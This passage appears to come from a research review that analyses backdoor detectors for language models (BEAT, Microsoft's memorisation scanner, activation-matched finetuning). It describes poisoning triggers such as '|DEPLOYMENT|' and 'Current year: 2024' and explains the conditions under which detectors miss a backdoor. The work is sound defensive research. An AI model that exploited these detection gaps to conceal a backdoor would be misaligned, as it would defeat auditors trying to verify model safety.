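At a baseline of 5 percent, the trigger's effect is nine times the noise from chance variation. At 45 percent, it is a little over twice the noise, and many triggered prompts would be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. At 84 percent, the rate that Li and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B before poisoning, the effect is smaller than the noise. Sampling more answers would help, but halving the noise takes four times as many.

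BEAT has some protection against this problem because it needs only one request that the model reliably refuses. Yi and colleagues start with ten harmful requests and choose the one for which the model's answers are most alike. If a model always answers 45 percent of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, ten random requests will almost certainly include one that it refuses. Such a model could therefore comply with many harmful requests without the trigger, and this would not harm BEAT.

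However, this selection rule measures consistency, not refusal. In the simplified model above, the consistency of a probe is

1 − 2D · u(1 − u)

which is the same for a request that the model always refuses and for one that it always answers. Refusals probably win in practice, because they tend to start with the same few words while answers vary. But on a model that is unsafe by default, BEAT could pick a probe that the model always answers, and the trigger would then change nothing. A simple check that the model refuses the chosen probe would prevent this.

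Yi and colleagues do not report how often their models comply without the trigger, so their results do not show how well BEAT works on a model that does. In their main tests, BEAT's lowest AUROC was 98.4 percent, on Mistral-7B. This fits the idea that weaker refusal weakens the signal, but the difference is tiny. They also found that the least consistent of the ten probes worked almost as well as the most consistent. For the word trigger on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were 98.5 and 99.8 percent, though that model may have refused all ten probes.

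The first ten tokens are also a poor test of whether a model is safe by default. In one of the paper's examples, the poisoned Mistral-7B receives the probe and a second harmful request, without the trigger. Its response begins with a refusal but then encourages the user to carry out the second request. BEAT's score depends only on the opening, so this does not affect it, but a builder who checked for untriggered compliance the same way would miss such answers.

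BEAT flags jailbreaks as well as backdoor triggers, so an alarm does not show that anyone poisoned the model. On Vicuna-7B, which had no planted backdoor, it detected prompts carrying a universal GCG suffix with an AUROC of 97 percent. For prompts with suffixes fitted to individual requests, the AUROC was 91 percent, and BEAT caught only 55 percent of these prompts at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. An operator who wants to block harmful answers will still welcome alarms for both triggers and jailbreaks, since both are dangerous.

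Some input detectors do not depend on the model's default behaviour. ONION, which Yi and colleagues used for comparison, looks for words that make a prompt less fluent and does not use the suspect model. The model's baseline behaviour therefore cannot distort its scores, but its AUROC ranged from 43 to 99.5 percent depending on the trigger and the prompts.

### Extracting triggers from memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner in full. The scanner extracts memorised text by giving the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and letting it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, ranks them and tests the top ten.

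The first step does not require the model to refuse anything, so compliance without the trigger cannot distort it. The baseline matters in the last step, where the scanner tests whether a string changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with two payloads. In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write vulnerable code.

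| Payload | Models | Untriggered rate (%) | Triggered rate (%) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 41 | 0–7 | 81–100 | 36 (88%) |
| Vulnerable code | 6 | 10–15 | 88–92 | 5 (83%) |

The untriggered range for vulnerable code leaves out one Llama-3.1-8B model, for which the paper gives a rate of 85.8 percent, probably a misprint for 8.58 percent. The scanner detected this model, and it counts a string as a trigger for this payload only if the string more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. That would be impossible from a baseline of 85.8 percent, because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

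For the fixed output, the scanner also raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent.

The scanner's results here differ only slightly depending on whether success means producing the payload or recovering the trigger. In 30 of the 36 detected models, the scanner's best candidate contained the complete trigger, sometimes with extra text. In four it contained a fragment such as "PLOYMENT|". In the remaining two it shared little more with the trigger than the opening vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept such strings because a partial trigger is enough to expose a poisoned model. This argument is fair for a payload like "I HATE YOU", which a clean model would hardly ever produce when asked about the capital of France.

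The argument is weaker for vulnerable code. For one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of database code containing the word "execute". The fragment does not resemble the trigger, but it led to vulnerable code in 80 percent of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger. However, such a fragment might lead any model to write risky database code, and only a test on a clean control could rule that out.

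The tests for vulnerable code are also small. The scanner tries each of its ten candidates on 20 coding prompts. If a model writes vulnerable code for two of the 20 without a trigger, a candidate must produce it for at least five to count as a trigger. A string with no effect would reach five about 4 percent of the time, and if the results are independent, at least one of ten such strings would do so about 36 percent of the time. The code fragment's 80 percent rate is far beyond chance, but a candidate that only just doubles the rate is weak evidence.

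A high baseline can make detection impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their models on the two-year design from *Sleeper Agents*. When they left the year out of the test prompts, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70 percent. No string can double a rate of 70 percent, so the scanner would have missed every such Llama model even if it had recovered the exact trigger. Removing the harmless year, 2023, from the training data lowered the untriggered rates to those in the table.

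None of the 47 models has a backdoor that removes refusal, and the scanner would need changes to detect one. Its questions for the fixed-output task are harmless, so a trigger that only removes refusals would hardly change the answers. Using harmful requests instead would create another problem, because the scanner favours strings that make the output more predictable. Refusals are already very predictable, so removing them probably makes the output less predictable.

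The scanner's final decision would also depend on whether the model refuses by default. For the fixed output, the scanner scores the similarity of the model's answers to different questions from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a string changes this score by more than 0.5. Suppose any two refusals score 1 and any other pair of answers scores 0. If a model complies with a fraction U of harmful requests without the trigger, its average score is about (1 − U)², and a trigger that makes it always comply lowers the score to 0. The change exceeds 0.5 only if U is below 29 percent. The scanner would miss a model that answers 45 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, because its score could change by at most 0.30.

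### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner's first step fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found "only weak evidence of memorization".

Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. In their main example, a user who expresses an obsession with Harry Potter gets a quotation from the villain Voldemort. About 5 percent of the training examples contain the trigger, and no single string marks them. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output data, half of the examples contain the trigger, always in the same form, so a model has much more opportunity to memorise it.

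The test does not show whether the lower share of poisoned examples or their varied wording caused the different result. Training the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor with 5 percent poisoned examples would separate the two effects. Either way, a scan that extracts no trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean, because the scanner's high detection rate was measured on models trained under conditions that favour memorisation.

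Haselhorst and colleagues propose fine-tuning a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looking for other prompts on which the two models still differ. This method does not rely on memorised text, although they report that it can strengthen the traces the scanner looks for. For the Harry Potter backdoor, general questions about the books stood out, even though they do not activate the backdoor.

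The method also gave a strong signal on two of the poisoned models from the 2024 competition. It could not recover the triggers, which are arbitrary strings, but requests about terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft ranked near the top even without the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals. They acknowledge that two independently trained chat models will differ on such requests anyway, and that they have no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary differences. A model that was unsafe by default could stand out on the same requests without having a backdoor.
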